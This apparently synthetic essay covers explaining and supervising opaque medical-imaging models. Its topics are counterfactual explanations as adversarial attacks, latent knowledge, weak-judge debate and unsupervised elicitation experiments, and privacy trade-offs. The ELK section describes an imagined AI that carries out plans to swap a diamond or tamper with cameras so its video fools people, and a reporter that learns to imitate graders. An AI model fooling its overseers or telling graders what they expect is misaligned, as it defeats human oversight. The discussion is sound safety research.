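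The other response is to leave the model unchanged and find new ways to describe the evidence it uses. Researchers have described part of the retinal signal in terms of vessel angles and branches, then taught it to people.

### When an explanation is also an attack

Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, for example an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that an adversarial attack uses the same calculation. For a model f and an input x, both look for the x′ that

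minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ and y′ ≠ f(x)

where d measures the size of the change and y′ is the new answer. For a loan application, the result is a sentence the applicant can understand. For a photograph, it is usually faint static.

Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, noticed that these resemble adversarial attacks and gave two reasons why the results differ. Attacks usually change many inputs slightly, while a good explanation changes only a few, and the altered pictures could not really occur. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers have changed a network's answer by altering a single pixel, which explains nothing even though people can see the change. Some altered pictures still fool networks after someone prints and photographs them, so they can occur in the world.

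Browne and Swift conclude that the difference is what the inputs mean to people. An applicant knows what income is and may have views on whether it should affect a loan, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. The same calculation could therefore explain an image classification if it changed meaningful quantities inside the network. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has an activity of 0.32. If the activity had been 0.87, the label would have been "car".

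In 2020, some researchers thought that few neurons had clear meanings. Cammarata has since found that nearly all last-layer neurons in an improved version of InceptionV1 are easy to interpret, which makes it more practical to explain a model's answer by naming the neurons that influenced it. But an attack could activate the hubcap neuron in a picture without hubcaps. The neuron would then have changed the answer, as the explanation stated, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the picture shows a hubcap. To correct this, the explanation would have to describe what activated the neuron, which could again be a pattern nobody can see.

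### A diagnosis that no specialist can see

Suppose a system like REDMOD reports early pancreatic cancer on a CT scan in which specialists see nothing wrong. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a fact latent for anyone who cannot observe it directly. In one of their examples, a drone sends its laser measurements to a person, who receives the same data as the drone's software but cannot interpret them. A radiologist is in a similar position with the scan. The tumour is latent for both the radiologist and the system, but the system may be better at inferring its presence.

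A latent fact can become observable later. Astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, about one degree from its calculated position. Later diagnoses can similarly test the scan reader's predictions. If it estimates a 4% risk of cancer within three years for each of 1,000 people, about 40 of them should develop it in that time. The hospital also has to follow the people the scan reader cleared to find out how many cancers were missed. Treating people because of the warnings complicates the check, since treatment may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed them.

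Other checks do not require waiting. Testing the system at other hospitals, repeating scans on a second machine and making controlled edits to the image can expose some shortcuts, even if nobody can see the pattern.

These checks measure how reliable the scan reader is overall, but they cannot show whether it is right about a particular patient. When a radiologist reports a visible mass, a colleague can look at it and may recognise it as a scar from an old operation. When the scan reader relies on evidence nobody can see, a doctor has only its record with other patients, and little way of knowing whether this patient differs from them in a way that matters.

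Follow-up can also miss a failure that affects few people. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients have cancer, and hospitals use a new type of scanner for 1% of all patients. If the scan reader detects 73% of cancers on the other scanners but only 40% on the new one, its overall detection rate falls from 73.0% to 72.7%. Chance alone typically moves a rate based on 1,000 cancers by about 1.4 points. Checking the new scanner's results separately would hardly help, because only about ten of its patients would have cancer.

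Some predictions cannot be checked against a later outcome. If a surgeon removes a small tumour, nobody can observe whether it would ever have harmed the patient. Browne and Swift make a similar point about loans, jobs and bail, where the prediction determines what happens. An applicant who never receives a loan cannot prove that they would have repaid it.

### Reporting what people would believe

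Where outcomes are missing, people might train the system to answer questions about what it has detected. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this could fail, using the example of an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the swap or tampering somewhere in its internal activity, even though the video does not show it.

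The developers therefore add a component called a reporter, which uses this internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on these cases. A direct translator puts the system's internal information into words, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead people, and the training data contain no such cases.

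Mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator. Suppose radiologists grade a system's reports on 1,000 scans and overlook 30 subtle tumours, each on a different scan. A human simulator would agree with them on all 1,000 scans, while a direct translator that detected every tumour would agree on only 970. A system trained on radiologists' approval could therefore learn to report no sign of cancer whenever a radiologist would see none, even if its internal activity distinguished those scans from healthy ones. Training on later diagnoses would correct this, but only for diseases that eventually become detectable.

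Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and describe how several ideas could fail:

- Extra cameras might help, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool them all.
- One person could operate the vault while trying to fool another, and the operator could supply the labels. This would penalise a reporter that imitated the person watching, but it could instead imitate a better-informed person.
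- AI assistants could help people understand more. But training a network to make predictions may be much cheaper than producing explanations that people can follow. For example, a program like AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might cost far less to train than one that could explain why a protein folds as it does.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describes rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to what actually happened. If the video is the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, a human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases.

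Friedl and colleagues prove that if the people or programs grading the answers make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, then every system that does as well as possible under that grading will imitate the graders. They also prove that even if the graders make no mistakes during training, a method that treats all equally capable systems alike may still produce an imitator, provided the graders would make mistakes in some other situation. The second result does not establish how likely this is, and it does not rule out methods that use a system's internal activity as well as its answers. Both results assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which is optimistic if the system uses patterns that nobody has named.

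### What experiments on supervision have measured

Recent experiments have tested how well weaker language models can judge stronger ones. These experiments used text, code and puzzles, so the judges could read all the evidence, unlike a doctor who cannot see what a scan-reading system detected.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems were correct. The stronger model argued for its solution, and in some trials a second copy of it acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. The judge's score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

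The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. The useful critics gave the judge something to check, such as an input for which a program fails. If a critic pointed to a texture nobody can see, a radiologist would have nothing to check by eye.

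Supervision also tends to get harder as the supervised model becomes stronger. Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, found this in all four oversight games they tested. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for detecting deception, using every pairing of four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model as judge and judged. Accuracy held up much better when the judge only extracted individual facts and a logic program combined them. With this method, even the smallest judge did well against the largest model. But the logic program can only combine facts the judge can establish, which don't include the presence of a texture the judge cannot see.

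*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a model's claim only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim will pass five checks less than once in 1,000 times. Testing a model that reads scans on data from five hospitals would not provide five independent checks if the hospitals all position patients the same way.

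Other methods try to extract true answers from a model without reliable human labels for the task. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these on harder data than usual. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

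Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could separate malicious computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Only one method had an AUC above 0.75. It learned from labelled examples of an easier task and reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. Medical screening has the same imbalance, since most people screened are healthy. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct labels to reveal them.

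Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried telling a model how reliable its evaluator was. They trained it to mark simple additions, using a reward that often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each training example described how easily the evaluator was swayed. At test time, they told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed. On average, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement. The method also requires developers to know when their evaluators are unreliable, but doctors, for example, may not know which tumours they overlook.

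### The price of familiar features

Developers could avoid some of these problems by restricting models to features that people recognise. Adversarial training does this only roughly. It made Mouton and colleagues' medical networks less accurate on ordinary images but usually more accurate on corrupted ones. That stability matters most where equipment changes often and nobody tracks outcomes. A hospital that follows its patients closely has more reason to keep the accuracy on ordinary images. The restriction could defeat the purpose of a system like REDMOD, which is meant to find cancers that specialists do not recognise.

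The effect on privacy is disputed. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct the faces in its training data. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) present evidence against the widely held view that such attacks work because the network stores too much information about its training images. They trained a network on faces with random labels, which it could only memorise, and the attack failed to reconstruct them. They then trained another network after deleting about 98% of the pixels in each picture. A separate network correctly identified 59% of the faces reconstructed from it, compared with 63% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete pictures.

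Torp and colleagues propose that the attacks work when a network relies on robust features, which look meaningful to people. To test this, they reversed adversarial training. They altered a picture of one person slightly until the network identified it as someone else, then trained the network to give that wrong answer. This pushes it towards non-robust features. In a comparison of ten networks, half of them trained this way, the share of reconstructed faces that could be identified fell from 84% to 6.5%. However, the training also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

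If they are right, restricting a network to features people recognise could make its training images easier to reconstruct. But the ten-network comparison tested only a move towards non-robust features, and they studied only high-resolution image classifiers, mostly for faces. The test measured whether the reconstructed faces were recognisable, but a medical network could reveal something private, such as whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data, without producing a recognisable picture.

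### Removing information that nobody can see

A hospital may want to prevent a model that reads scans from using a patient's race, but nobody can remove that information by eye, since it remains even in X-rays filtered beyond recognition. Browne and Swift note that the factors people want to exclude are spread across many pixels, as are the ones they want to keep. Someone who cannot see the signal in the original image cannot tell whether an edited copy still contains it, even if the copy is badly blurred or looks unchanged.

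A better test is to train a new network to predict race from the edited images. If it succeeds, the images still contain information about race, but failure does not prove that the information is gone, because another network might detect it. Restricting the scan reader to features that people recognise would not solve the problem either, because visible features such as body build also differ on average between racial groups.

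The hospital can still check whether the scan reader works equally well for different racial groups by using later diagnoses to compare how often it misses disease or raises false alarms in each group. The hospital needs a record of each patient's race to do this, even if it never gives that record to the scan reader.
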